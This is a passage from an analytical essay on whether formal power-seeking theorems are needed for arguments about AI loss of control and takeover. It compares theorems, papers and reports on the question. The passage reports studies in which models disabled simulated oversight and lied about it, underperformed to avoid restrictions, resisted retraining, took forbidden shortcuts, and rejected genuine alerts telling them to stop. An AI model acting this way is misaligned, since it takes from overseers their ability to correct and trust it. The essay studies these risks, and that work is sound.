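| January 2025 | Five | Wrong goals will disproportionately lead to behaviour that undermines control. |
| February 2026 | None | A misaligned system might resist shutdown in order to go on pursuing its goal. |

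The concern about loss of control survived without the theorems. The 2026 edition still treats loss of control as a serious possibility, and it keeps the reasoning behind the coffee example, since a system that resists shutdown *in order to* go on pursuing its goal is acting on the incentive that example describes. The claim about "disproportionately" is gone, but the table cannot show that it was dropped *because* the theorems were.

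The evidence changed between the two editions. The 2026 edition could cite laboratory tests in which models, after researchers told them to achieve a goal at all costs, disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. It could also cite models that scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities when told that a high score would lead to restrictions. Experiments like these may have given the argument the support that the theorems gave it in 2025. If so, the argument could do without the theorems in 2026, but it may still have needed them a year earlier, when much of this evidence did not exist.

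The structure changed too. The January 2025 section covered whether future systems will have the capabilities to undermine control and whether they would use them. The 2026 section adds a third factor, the environment in which people deploy a system, and focuses on cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It does not explain why the claim is missing, which could have been cut in the reorganisation for many reasons, including lack of space.

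The first two rows show that the wording can change between editions even when the mathematical support stays much the same. In May 2024 the claim was about "many" agents in an idealised model, and by January 2025 it was about what wrong goals "will disproportionately" do. Another change of wording in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about how much the argument depended on the theorems. The rebuilt argument above is a better test because it holds everything else in the January 2025 text fixed. It supports the same reading of "disproportionately", provided that the word refers to a share of all wrong goals.

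### How much confidence goes with the theorem

Wording is only part of the loss. Let *H* be the claim that the theorem applies to a given AI system, and *C* the conclusion that the system will try to undermine human control. A reader's credence in *C* (the probability they give it) is an average over the case where *H* is true and the case where it is false:

P(*C*) = P(*H*) P(*C*|*H*) + P(not *H*) P(*C*|not *H*)

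P(*C*|*H*) is the probability of *C* if *H* is true. If the reader then learns that *H* is false, their credence in *C* becomes P(*C*|not *H*). Because P(not *H*) is 1 − P(*H*), the fall works out as

P(*C*) − P(*C*|not *H*) = P(*H*) [P(*C*|*H*) − P(*C*|not *H*)]

Suppose two readers both give *H* a probability of 0.3, and both would give *C* a probability of 0.9 if *H* were true. They disagree about how likely *C* is if *H* is false. The first reader thinks there are plenty of other reasons to worry and sets P(*C*|not *H*) at 0.5, so her credence in *C* is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62. When she learns that the theorem does not apply, her credence drops to 0.50, a loss of less than a fifth. The second reader agrees with her about the theorem but sets P(*C*|not *H*) at 0.05. His credence starts at 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.305 and drops to 0.05, a loss of more than four fifths.

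The formula also shows that neither reader could have lost more than 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, because the possibility that *H* is true never contributed more than that. A theorem that probably doesn't apply to real systems can't account for much of anyone's credence.

The formula applies to someone who believes *H* is false, whereas the deletion check only sets *H* aside without assuming it is false. The two can give quite different answers, because learning that *H* is false also provides information about the system.

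If *H* is false, the damage to the argument depends on why. The January 2025 writers mention two weaknesses of the mathematical models that illustrate this. If *H* fails only because some ways of generalising from training are more likely than others, that undermines the count of goals but doesn't affect the coffee argument, since a system with a wrong goal would still have a reason to avoid being switched off. If *H* fails because AI systems have nothing that deserves to be called a goal, the coffee argument fails too, because a system without goals loses nothing when someone switches it off. The second reader's figure of 0.05 makes sense if he has this kind of failure in mind.

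To put a number on suspension, ask each reader how likely *C* would be if the system met the theorem's hypotheses but nobody had ever proved the theorem. Such a system would have stable goals and plan well, so the coffee argument would apply to it. Say that both readers answer 0.6. This figure replaces 0.9 in the first formula, and everything else stays the same:

- The first reader's credence becomes 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.53, a loss of 0.09.
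- The second reader's becomes 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.215, also a loss of 0.09.

So the theorem contributed the same amount for both readers. The rest of the drop in the second reader's credence, from 0.215 to 0.05, comes from learning that the system is not the goal-directed planner he feared. If a reader's credence drops sharply after a critic shows that a theorem doesn't apply, the critic should not assume that the credence depended mostly on the theorem.

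Whether the theorem is needed or replaceable depends on how the conclusion is worded, not only on these figures. The first reader's conclusion would still hold after a loss of 0.09 if she had claimed only that *C* is more likely than not, but not if she had claimed that *C* is at least 60 per cent likely.

### A theorem in a footnote

Carlsmith's footnote about Turner and colleagues comes at the most important step in his discussion of power-seeking, where he asks why anyone should expect a system that plans in pursuit of problematic objectives to seek power in unintended ways. He answers that power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition".

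This part of Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on the theorem, and deleting the footnote changes nothing in the main text. He concludes that "in general and by default, we should expect" such a system to seek power on some inputs. He doesn't say what share of possible goals would have this effect, so his conclusion doesn't depend on counting them. Near the start of his report, he also says he aims to avoid relying on models of "utility function maximization", which is the kind of model the theorem is about.

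Carlsmith offers other support instead, some of it experimental. Researchers at the AI company OpenAI trained two teams of AI players to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. They rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, and gave neither team a direct reward for touching the objects. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks. The seekers learned to use ramps to get in, and the hiders responded by learning to take the ramps first and lock them away. Carlsmith treats this as a rudimentary example of systems discovering that resources are useful. He admits that the environment is very simple, that it is unclear how much planning the players did, and that nobody was trying to discourage them from seizing things.

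Carlsmith worries that talk of "planning" and "strategic awareness" might mislead, so in another footnote he deletes both concepts and sketches the argument without them. This version starts with a system that reliably brings about some type of outcome in a wide range of complex circumstances. If we should expect this behaviour to carry over to a new circumstance, and seeking power there would help bring the outcome about, then we should expect the system to seek power there. He concedes that much depends on the claim that the behaviour will carry over, and that the case is weaker if developers trained the system to produce the outcome without any power-seeking that they could observe.

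The theorem could not have helped him with this worry. It applies to optimal policies, which by definition take every opportunity to increase their reward, so it assumes what he is unsure of. He loses very little by leaving it in a footnote, since at most it might make a reader slightly more confident that the informal reasoning contains no mistakes.

### How a rebuilt argument can cheat

After a theorem is deleted, its claim often stays in the argument as an intuition. The January 2025 writers call their informal explanation the "core intuition" behind the mathematical results, and it begins with "most goals". The explanation contains no mathematics, so a reader who has struck out the results could easily keep all of it and report that the conclusion survives. But that reader would have kept the quantifier "most", which was the main thing the mathematics contributed.

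A similar problem arises when Carlsmith suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has, and says that, other things equal, having more options makes it more likely that the agent can reach an outcome it prefers. Whether this claim needs a theorem depends on how the agent gets the extra options. An agent that finds money in the street can still do everything it could do before, so its best available outcome cannot get worse, and we don't need a theorem to see that. But an agent choosing between shutdown and staying on has to give up one set of outcomes to get another. Even if the other set is much larger, the single outcome the agent gave up may still be the best one for a particular goal. To say that the larger set *usually* contains the outcome the agent prefers, someone has to count goals, as Turner and colleagues do, or find evidence about which goals are likely.

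One way to catch this is to ask, for each line of the rebuilt argument, how someone could have defended it before the theorem was proved. Many lines will have such a defence. Omohundro and Bostrom made their arguments before the power-seeking theorems, for example, so a rebuilt argument may say "many goals" or "a wide range of goals" and give their reasons.

Hindsight is harder to catch because it leaves no suspicious word in the rebuilt argument. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample to the natural assumption that an action leading to more power must be the best action for more goals. Anyone who has read their paper will avoid this mistake when rebuilding the argument, perhaps without noticing. The rebuilt version then looks as safe as the proof, and the theorem seems to have added nothing, even though the work of proving it exposed the error. A fair record of what is lost by deleting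 the theorem should include any mistake that the informal argument would probably have contained without it.

A critic who wants the argument to fail can also cheat by rebuilding it badly, for example without the premise that the system understands its own situation, and then claiming that only the theorem supported the conclusion.

### The nonsense math effect

Even an honest reader may give a theorem too much credit because it is mathematics. Eriksson tested for something like this in *The nonsense math effect* (2012). He had moved from pure mathematics to social science, where he thought people often used mathematics badly and admired it too much.

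Eriksson recruited 200 American adults through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All reported a postgraduate degree, usually a master's, and experience of reading research reports. Each person read the abstracts of two published papers, one about food-sharing among the Meriam people of the Torres Strait and one about how a criminal record affects job applicants. They then rated the quality of the research in each from 0 to 100. Eriksson had added a sentence to the end of one abstract, chosen at random, that announced a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave an equation. He had adapted the sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and it made no sense in either abstract.

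On average, people rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher than the other one. The difference varied with the subject of their degree:

| Subject of degree | People | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 points |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 points |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 points |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 points |
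| Everyone | 200 | 4.7 points |

The advantage was statistically significant in the last two groups and overall. Practice in reading research did not seem to protect anyone, since the effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100.

The effect is modest. Individual differences in rating had a standard deviation of 21 points, more than four times the average advantage. The medical group is so small that its result is compatible with no effect, or with one as large as the social scientists'. Eriksson notes that he did not test why the groups differed, and that the cause might be something other than mathematical training. He mentions a related study by Weisberg and colleagues (2008), in which non-experts found explanations of psychological phenomena more satisfying when they contained irrelevant neuroscience, and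 experts did not. His own experiment seems to have no published replication, so it would be unwise to rely on the exact numbers.

The theorems in AI risk arguments are also not nonsense, and a relevant theorem is sometimes a good reason to rate an argument more highly. Adapting Eriksson's design would therefore require at least three versions of the same passage: one with the theorem, one without it, and one that replaces it with a genuine but irrelevant theorem. If readers found the first and third versions equally convincing, and both more convincing than the second, they would be responding to the presence of mathematics rather than its content. The experiment would be particularly worth running on a text like the International AI Safety Report, which is written for policymakers, many of whom have degrees in the subjects where Eriksson found the effect.

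### Asking someone who has not seen the theorem

The best protection against all of these errors is to ask someone who has not seen the theorem to rebuild the argument. This person should get the evidence and a question but not the original conclusion, since people who know the expected conclusion tend to find a way to reach it. For the January 2025 passage, they would read about the coin and the summaries, then answer a question like, "If a capable AI system acquired a goal that nobody intended, would it try to undermine human control, and how often would that happen?" They would write down the strongest answer they were willing to defend, with their reasons, before anyone compared it with the published sentence.

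The right person to rebuild the argument may be hard to find. Most people who work on AI risk have already heard that "most goals" lead to power-seeking, whether or not they have read a proof. Someone from outside the field will be less influenced by this claim but may miss a good argument that any specialist would think of, which would make the theorem look more necessary than it is. It helps to ask several people, perhaps including an economist or a safety engineer, and then to let a defender of the original argument point out any non-mathematical support they missed.

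For well-known arguments, a text written before the theorem can show what the argument looks like without it. Bostrom's case for instrumental convergence predates the theorems about it. He didn't say what share of all possible goals it applies to, which is some evidence that the informal reasoning doesn't provide that figure.

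## Looking for other routes to the same conclusion

A theorem is replaceable if something else supports the same conclusion. Deleting the theorem tests one writer's argument, but the claim may have other defences which that writer never mentioned. The second check is a search for them:

1. Fix the exact wording of the claim, including its quantifier.
2. List every other derivation of it, whether mathematical, informal or experimental.
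3. Write the assumptions of each derivation in a table, with one row per route.
4. Find the assumptions that several routes share, and estimate how likely each of these is to be false.

The last step matters because routes that share a weak assumption fail together. Suppose that two routes to a claim each have a 40 per cent chance of failing, which means that they turn out to give the claim no support. If they are independent, both fail with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Now suppose that both rely on one assumption, which has a 30 per cent chance of being false. Each route still fails 40 per cent of the time overall, so when the assumption is true, each must fail with a probability *q* such that 0.3 + 0.7*q* = 0.4. That makes *q* 1/7. If these remaining failures are independent of each other, the chance that both routes fail is

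0.3 + 0.7 × (1/7)² ≈ 0.314

The second route has reduced the risk from 40 per cent to 31 per cent, when an independent one would have reduced it to 16. Adding more routes of the same kind hardly helps. Five independent routes would all fail about 1 per cent of the time, but five that share the assumption would all fail just over 30 per cent of the time. (Even then the claim might be true. It would only have lost its support.)

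The example here is the claim that most capable AI agents would tend to gain or keep power, whatever their goals. The usual citation is the 2021 theorem about optimal policies, so the question is what other support the claim has.

### Taking resources from places the agent ignores

The lemma described earlier shows that an agent loses nothing by taking spare resources from a region it doesn't care about. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also give conditions under which it *must* take them. They define a "cheap lunch" as a course of action in one region that returns all the resources put into it and at some point yields new ones. Their example is solar panels, which eventually return the energy used to make them. If the new resources would let the agent do better in the rest of the universe than it ever could without resources from the region, every optimal strategy extracts something from the region.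 This holds even if the agent cares about the region a little, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could possibly lose there.

They illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a string of bits. The agent can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, or use a unit to flip a 0 to a 1 or back. It wants as many 1s as possible, and gives some regions more weight than others. If it gives no weight to the region where humans live, and there are enough 0s elsewhere to flip, it burns every bit in the human region or all but one. If it does give that region some weight, it still burns nearly every bit there or sets it to 1, which is also bad for humans who want a different pattern.

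This route applies to any goal that leaves the agent sufficiently indifferent to some region containing useful resources. It needs a claim about how common such goals are only at the final step, from "these agents" to "most agents". Its weak point is the assumption that the agent always finds the best strategy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that no real system could literally do this, and that their model can't show when a more limited system would start to behave the same way.

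### Agents that someone could redirect

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent chooses optimally. Its agents can choose in almost any way, as long as changing some setting, such as the reward function, would redirect their choices. The paper calls such agents retargetable.

In the earlier example with rewards 3, 2 and 1, swapping shutdown's reward with that of either other end state redirects an agent that would shut down. Each ordering that favours shutdown therefore corresponds to two that favour going on. In general, suppose that *n* shuffles each turn any setting that favours option A into one that favours option B, and that they never produce the same setting twice. Then at least *n* times as many settings favour B as favour A. This answers the 2021 paper's open question of whether more symmetries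 produce a stronger tendency.

The agent doesn't need to maximise anything. A machine that chose option A only when its dial, numbered from 1 to 6, stood at 1 would also be retargetable. But it matters whether someone can redirect the agent's choice of actions or its choice of final outcomes. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has five possible actions, and Turner and Tadepalli suppose that the player will die unless it starts by climbing down a ladder. An agent that picks the action with the highest immediate reward will, for most settings, pick one of the other four and die. An agent that picks among final outcomes will usually climb down, because a living player can reach many more outcomes.

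The application to real AI depends on the further claim that better learning algorithms are more retargetable over outcomes, which Turner and Tadepalli label as speculation. DQN, an early game-playing algorithm, explores so poorly that it never leaves the first room of the game, whatever the rewards elsewhere. A better explorer would find the other rooms, so changing the rewards could send it there. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that trained agents have not been dangerous so far because they couldn't learn such complicated behaviour. They also list cases that their results don't cover, including AI whose goals match human interests and AI that nobody can retarget.

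Krakovna and Kramar apply the same theorem to trained agents. They consider every goal for which the agent's behaviour during training was optimal, since all of these goals are consistent with its training. Then they put the agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or continue. Shuffling the rewards of states that the agent never visited in training doesn't affect how it behaved there, so the shuffled goals are still consistent with the training. If shutting down is best for one of these goals, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent could revisit repeatedly makes continuing best, because the agent can now collect the larger reward many times. If there are *n* such states, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals favour continuing, ignoring ties, which is 90 per cent for nine states.

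Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions: the agent learns a goal, training picks that goal at random from those that fit the training data, there are finitely many states and actions, rewards are never negative, the agent cares enough about later rewards, and it cannot get back from the new situation to any state it saw in training. The assumption that rewards are never negative is easy to miss. If every step gave the agent a negative reward, as it might for a system trained to finish quickly, then returning to a state repeatedly would only add to the penalty, and shutting down could be the better choice.

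The assumption that goals are chosen at random is even more doubtful, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives an informal argument that doesn't need it. A system with misaligned goals that expects punishment for bad behaviour will behave well during training and earn high reward, which reinforces the misaligned goals behind that behaviour. Once it notices that training is over, it seeks power more openly. Training that favours dangerous goals in this way would make power-seeking more likely than a random draw would, but someone has to show that training works like this.

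### Power as a range of possibilities

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) thinks that the earlier theorems assume too much about agents' goals and the situations they face. His agent moves through a decision tree, where its choices alternate with chance events until it reaches one of a finite number of final outcomes. It maximises expected utility, and its utilities for the outcomes can be anything. Since nobody knows these utilities, Tarsney treats them as random and assumes only that swapping the utilities of two outcomes makes a goal neither more nor less likely, that no range of goals has zero probability, and that the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all the outcomes.

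Tarsney defines an agent's power as the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery gives each outcome a probability. If one situation offers every lottery that another does, plus others, a random agent choosing between them is more than 50 per cent likely to choose the larger range. If the larger range extends the smaller one in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival fits this pattern with a little idealisation, because a dead agent has only one lottery and a living agent could get the same one by doing nothing.

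However, real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of options by power can cover all such choices and still predict what random agents will do. His proof applies to three or more outcomes, but suppose there are four. Option A lets the agent rule out one outcome and gives the other three equal chances. Option B lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that dislikes one outcome and is equally happy with the rest will choose A, because A is certain to avoid that outcome and B would avoid it with probability 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome will choose B, which gives it a 1/2 chance of getting that outcome instead of 1/3. We therefore can't predict which option most agents would choose without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

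An important exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no expected utility maximiser can expect to do better than having it. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, and an agent that would otherwise have little influence might accept large costs or risks to get it. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts a good deal about systems with a real chance of dominating everyone else. It may predict little about systems with powerful rivals, for which a bid for power is dangerous and rules out other things they might want.

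### What current models do

All of these routes involve reasoning about hypothetical agents. The alternative is to observe real ones, which requires no theory of where their goals come from. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of systems released up to mid-2025. Two of the studies concern self-preservation. One tested 16 models in staged crises, and the models acted to preserve themselves, but the scenario left them no way to protect their goals except harmful action. In the other, a model acted to protect its preferences from retraining, but it did so far less when researchers no longer told it explicitly about the threat. The reviewers call the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", which grades the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. The models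 might have been playing a role or following instructions.

Two benchmarks from 2026 use more ordinary settings. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) had seven models run a simulated Linux machine for 2,800 tasks. An AI judge flagged 51 tasks as power-seeking, and human reviewers rejected 11 of those flags. After this correction, the models' rates ranged from 0 to about 5 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, but it often started later tasks in its queue without waiting for instructions, which Azarm and colleagues attribute partly to hallucination. Threatening to terminate models that performed badly did not raise the average rate. However, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of genuine security alerts that told it to abandon its work, arguing that they were attempts to trick it. The benchmark scores this separately, as resistance to goal changes, so the low power-seeking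 rates leave out some behaviour that would worry anyone who needed to stop the system.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on office tasks that had an official procedure and a shortcut, which in most versions broke the rules. In one task, a team was about to run out of cloud credits, and the model could take some from another team without the required approval. The models took the shortcut, or something like it, in 86 of 1,680 trials (5.1 per cent). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 for none. When the official procedure was blocked, the rate rose from 4 in 210 to 37 in 210. Stressing how much was at stake made no difference.

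The most informative comparison is between two versions in which the rules allowed the shortcut, but it helped with the task in only one. Models took it 7.6 percentage points less often when it didn't help. This suggests that they took it partly because it was useful, which is the mechanism that instrumental convergence relies on. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues add that their results don't by themselves confirm the instrumental convergence thesis. Bending a rule to finish one job shows that the shortcut serves that job, while the thesis is about means that serve many different final goals.

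### The independence table

| Route | How the agent chooses | Where its goals come from | What else the route needs | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | Always finds the best strategy | Any goal that is nearly indifferent to some region | Regions with resources that repay the cost of taking them | It takes those resources |
| Turner and Tadepalli | Any way that someone could redirect | An even count over shuffled settings | Redirection works on outcomes, not just actions | It tends towards the larger set of outcomes |
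| Krakovna and Kramar | Best policy for the goal it learned | A random pick from goals that fit the training | No negative rewards, and a new situation cut off from training | It tends to avoid shutdown |
| Tarsney | Maximises expected utility | Random, with no outcome favoured | Options that one can rank by power | It tends to choose the more powerful position |
| *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* | Plans in pursuit of broad goals | Training reinforces goals that motivate power-seeking | The system can tell when training ends | It seeks power after training |
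| Tests of current models | No assumption | No assumption | Behaviour carries over to real use and to stronger systems | Some models occasionally break rules to finish a task |

The third column is the most worrying because Turner and Tadepalli, Krakovna and Kramar, and Tarsney all share an assumption with the 2021 theorem. They treat goals, or the settings that produce them, as if nothing favoured one over its shuffled versions. But developers try hard to favour some goals over others, and training might favour some that nobody intended. A reader who thinks the assumption has a 30 per cent chance of being close enough to the truth can give at most a 30 per cent chance that any of these arguments succeeds. Adding another theorem that relies on the same assumption won't raise that limit.

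This complicates the verdict of "replaceable". Anyone who deletes the 2021 theorem can cite Turner and Tadepalli's more general theorem instead. But if the problem with the first theorem was that it counts goals equally, the replacement has the same problem. The claim may still need one of the two theorems, even if it doesn't need either one in particular.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares avoid that assumption until their last step, but they assume a perfect maximiser. The argument from training avoids it by making a different claim about what training favours. The tests of current models are the most independent, since they would be just as informative if nobody had proved a theorem about power, but they are also the furthest from the claim. Rates of around 5 per cent or less don't support "most", and they don't refute it either, because the claim is about more capable systems than the ones tested.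 Uuk and colleagues likewise say that their review does not disconfirm the theoretical arguments.

### Gallow's random agent

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, accepts many of the same starting points but reaches a different conclusion. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and grants, for the sake of argument, that she has desires, that they are a random sample of all possible desires, and that she pursues them rationally. He also finds it plausible that some of the things on Bostrom's list, such as resources, would be valuable for her to have. But like Thorstad, he rejects the inference that she would therefore pursue them. If all Sia wants is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to hoard resources or improve her own mind would only delay her.

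Gallow then works out what random desires do make more likely, and finds three biases:

- Sia favours acts that leave less to chance. An act that might lead to many different results averages out her feelings about all of them, so it is seldom her favourite or her least favourite. In his illustration with three acts, she chooses the most predictable one about 38 per cent of the time and the least predictable about 29 per cent.
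- She tends to preserve her desires. If keeping them lets her choose later between two prizes, and changing them guarantees that she will take the first, she is more than 50 per cent likely to keep them.
- She favours choices that lead to more choices. Offer her one prize a day, with the game ending as soon as she takes one. If there are five prizes and she is equally likely to prefer any of them, the first is her favourite only one time in five, so she waits four times out of five.

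Only the second bias is on Bostrom's list. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, new technology or cognitive enhancement. The third bias is not a bias towards survival, because it can favour risking death. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Playing leads to more choices, so if her desires are random, she is much more likely to play.

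Tarsney finds that survival is a convergent goal and Gallow doesn't, largely because they let the agent care about different things. Tarsney's agent cares only about final outcomes, so surviving and doing nothing gets it exactly what dying would. Gallow's agent, Sia, may also care how an outcome comes about, and may prefer a world in which it chose to die. In that case, no act offers everything that another does, so Tarsney's simplest results don't apply. For a single decision between two acts, Gallow proves that Sia is equally likely to prefer either. Tarsney discusses agents that dislike seeking power for its own sake, and suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, such a dislike is no more likely than a liking for it. But he hasn't proved that the two cancel out.

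Gallow's third bias and the power-seeking theorems both come from counting goals without favouring any, so the bias doesn't independently support the theorems. His negative results also assume random desires. If training makes some goals far more common than others, his finding that Sia has no general bias towards gathering resources is as uninformative about real systems as the theorems are. He accepts this and ends by calling for empirical work on what desires, if any, AI systems are likely to have.

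### A book without a theorem

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building superintelligent AI with anything like current methods would kill everyone. This conclusion is much stronger than a tendency to seek power, and they reach it without a theorem. They argue that developers grow AI systems by automatically adjusting billions of numbers, and don't understand the result well enough to choose its goals. Training a system to succeed at hard tasks makes it act as though it wants things, but its goals will match its training only loosely. Evolution similarly shaped humans to seek energy-rich food, and they invented calorie-free sweeteners. Almost nothing such a system might want would be best achieved by keeping humans alive and free, so it would take the resources that humans need, and humans would lose the fight.

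This argument doesn't rely on the power-seeking theorems, but it isn't a fully independent route. "Almost nothing it might want" is a claim about the share of possible goals, which the theorems are meant to measure. The step about resources is close to the mechanism in the model that Soares published with Benson-Tilsen nine years earlier. The book mainly adds an account of why training would produce strange goals, and that account needs its own evidence.

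In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, object that Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies on analogies and stories instead of evidence from real AI systems, and that nobody could test its theory before the catastrophe it predicts. On the general worry about prediction, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that some outcomes are easy to foresee even when the details are not. For example, nobody can predict where each molecule will go, but an ice cube in hot water will melt. They also point to models that have already cheated on tasks, and argue that good behaviour from systems too weak to take over is poor evidence about systems that could take over.

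The last reply is the strongest, and it also applies to the benchmarks above. Uuk and colleagues similarly argue that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities under realistic conditions. That would explain why good evidence is scarce, but it wouldn't justify being confident without it. It is easy to predict that an ice cube will melt because people have watched many melt and have a well-tested theory of heat, but they have no comparable observations or theory for superintelligence.

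### Counting too many routes

The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report cited five papers for its claim about "most" ways of generalising, but papers in this literature can easily be versions of the same route. For instance, Krakovna and Kramar's Theorem 1 is Turner and Tadepalli's Theorem 3.6 in slightly different notation. A reader can tell a reformulation from a new route by asking what discovery would defeat one but not the other. Evidence that trained agents usually return to familiar situations would weaken Krakovna and Kramar's result but not Turner and Tadepalli's, while an error in the shared theorem would invalidate both. Two routes aren't independent just because they use different notation or come from different journals or fields. A shared author is a reason to look harder, but doesn't by itself show that one route depends on the other.

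The other common mistake is to accept an argument for a claim that is only similar to the original. Krakovna and Kramar prove a result about avoiding shutdown, but a system could resist being switched off without trying to gain anything. Gallow's Sia tends to protect her desires, which might make her resist retraining, but it doesn't follow that she would gather resources. The rule-breaking in *Instrumental Choices* shows that models sometimes act on an incentive within a task. Each of these results needs another premise to support the claim about power.

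Even a sound argument for that claim may not establish everything a risk argument needs. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any one friend's suggestion. Each has absolute power over the toppings, in Tarsney's sense, without having taken power from anyone else. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's gain in power is at least partly another's loss. Tarsney leaves open how often seeking power would mean disempowering others, and anyone making an argument for catastrophic risk has to answer that question.

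## Comparing what the theorem proves with what the conclusion needs

A theorem can be relevant to an argument and still prove less than the conclusion needs. It can also prove far more, in which case weaker evidence might have been enough. The third check is to write the theorem's conclusion next to the claim that it has to support, and compare the two on four scales:

- quantifier: all, most or some
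- modality: must, tends to or may
- degree: how much power, and what kind
- subject: goals, optimal policies or trained systems

A theorem can be strong in one respect and still too weak in another to support the conclusion. For example, a theorem about *every* optimal policy implies nothing about trained systems without a bridge premise connecting the two.

The table compares Turner and colleagues' shutdown result with two claims that a writer might cite it to support. One is Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which Thorstad thinks the argument from power-seeking needs. The other is the fourth of Carlsmith's six premises.

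| Scale | Shutdown theorem | Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | Carlsmith's fourth premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifier | At least half of the shuffled versions of any reward function | A wide range of agents | Some deployed systems |
| Modality | Tend to | Would be likely to | Will, if the earlier premises are true |
| Degree | Staying out of one inescapable state | Enough power to disempower humanity permanently and catastrophically | Enough power-seeking to cause, say, $1 trillion of damage in total |
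| Subject | Policies that maximise average reward in a finite model | Intelligent agents | AI systems that people are using |

The theorem's "tend to" is another quantifier, because it refers to the count of shuffled goals. It doesn't describe how often any one agent would resist, which is what the phrase would mean in ordinary English.

Degrees of power are hard to compare because "power" has several meanings. Levinstein and Rushing (2023) distinguish three in *Robustness and Resource Control*. Resource control power is control over things that matter to humanity, including other people's decisions. An agent has goal robust power if it is well placed to achieve its own goal whatever happens, like a traveller who can afford a taxi to the airport if the bus breaks down. An agent has goal agnostic power if an observer who doesn't know its goal would still expect it to succeed. This third meaning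 is close to Turner and colleagues' definition.

Levinstein and Rushing argue that an agent with a distant goal will predictably seek goal robust power, but that the danger to humanity comes mainly from resource control. An agent can seek one without the other. They observe that most people would accept an easy $10 million, but many would go out of their way to avoid becoming President of the United States. A theorem about goal robust power therefore needs another premise to support a claim about resource control.

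### From goals to catastrophe

Two steps separate Goal Realization from Catastrophic Goal Pursuit in Thorstad's account. The first, to Goal Pursuit, goes from claiming that something would help achieve goals to claiming that agents would probably pursue it. The second, to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, raises the degree to which they would pursue it. Thorstad hopes to receive his salary every month, so he pursues money to some degree. Far fewer people would seek great power at serious cost to others, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. He thinks this is partly because most people find the idea of ruling the world unappealing, and not only because they expect to fail.

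Thorstad then raises three challenges to the theorem by Turner and colleagues. His earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), raises five and also applies them to the model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares. One of the five, which he later dropped as a separate heading, is the "wise fool" problem, in which writers imagine an agent clever enough to overpower humanity but model it with a kind of learning too simple to explain human thought.

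### Premise shifting

According to Thorstad, the theorem supports a different premise from the one in dispute. He reads Turner and colleagues as arguing for Shutdown Avoidance, the claim that an agent whose goals would disempower humanity is likely to resist attempts to switch it off. Shutdown Avoidance would answer the objection that we could just unplug such an agent. But it assumes that the agent has such goals, which a defender of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit has to show.

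Gallow considers two ways to close the gap. The first is that an agent that wants to keep its options open might take every resource it can. But Gallow argues that disempowering humans could also close off options, for instance by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. The second is that it might be enough for the agent to seek power in the paper's technical sense. But an agent could seek that kind of power in order to save the whales.

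Thorstad is right about what the paper proves, and Turner and colleagues present the step to resources as a conjecture. But his version of the premise is too narrow. The theorem is about most reward functions, including harmless-looking ones, and doesn't assume the agent already wants anything catastrophic. If a system that runs an electrical grid would rather stay on and its engineers want to turn it off, they are in conflict whatever its goal is. Making sure nobody *ever* turns it off could require a lot of control over many people.

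Thorstad accepts that the argument would work if agents saw disempowering humanity as necessary for avoiding shutdown. They would only need to see it as their best option, which depends on their alternatives. Levinstein and Rushing can imagine a system turning on people because people threaten its survival, but also one that wants people around to trade with because it has no physical presence of its own. The theorem doesn't help determine which is more likely.

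### Threat durability and Dreamland

Thorstad calls a threat durable if nobody can easily fix it. To show that the threat in the theorem may not be durable, he replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. Only harmless things happen there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem about actions implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

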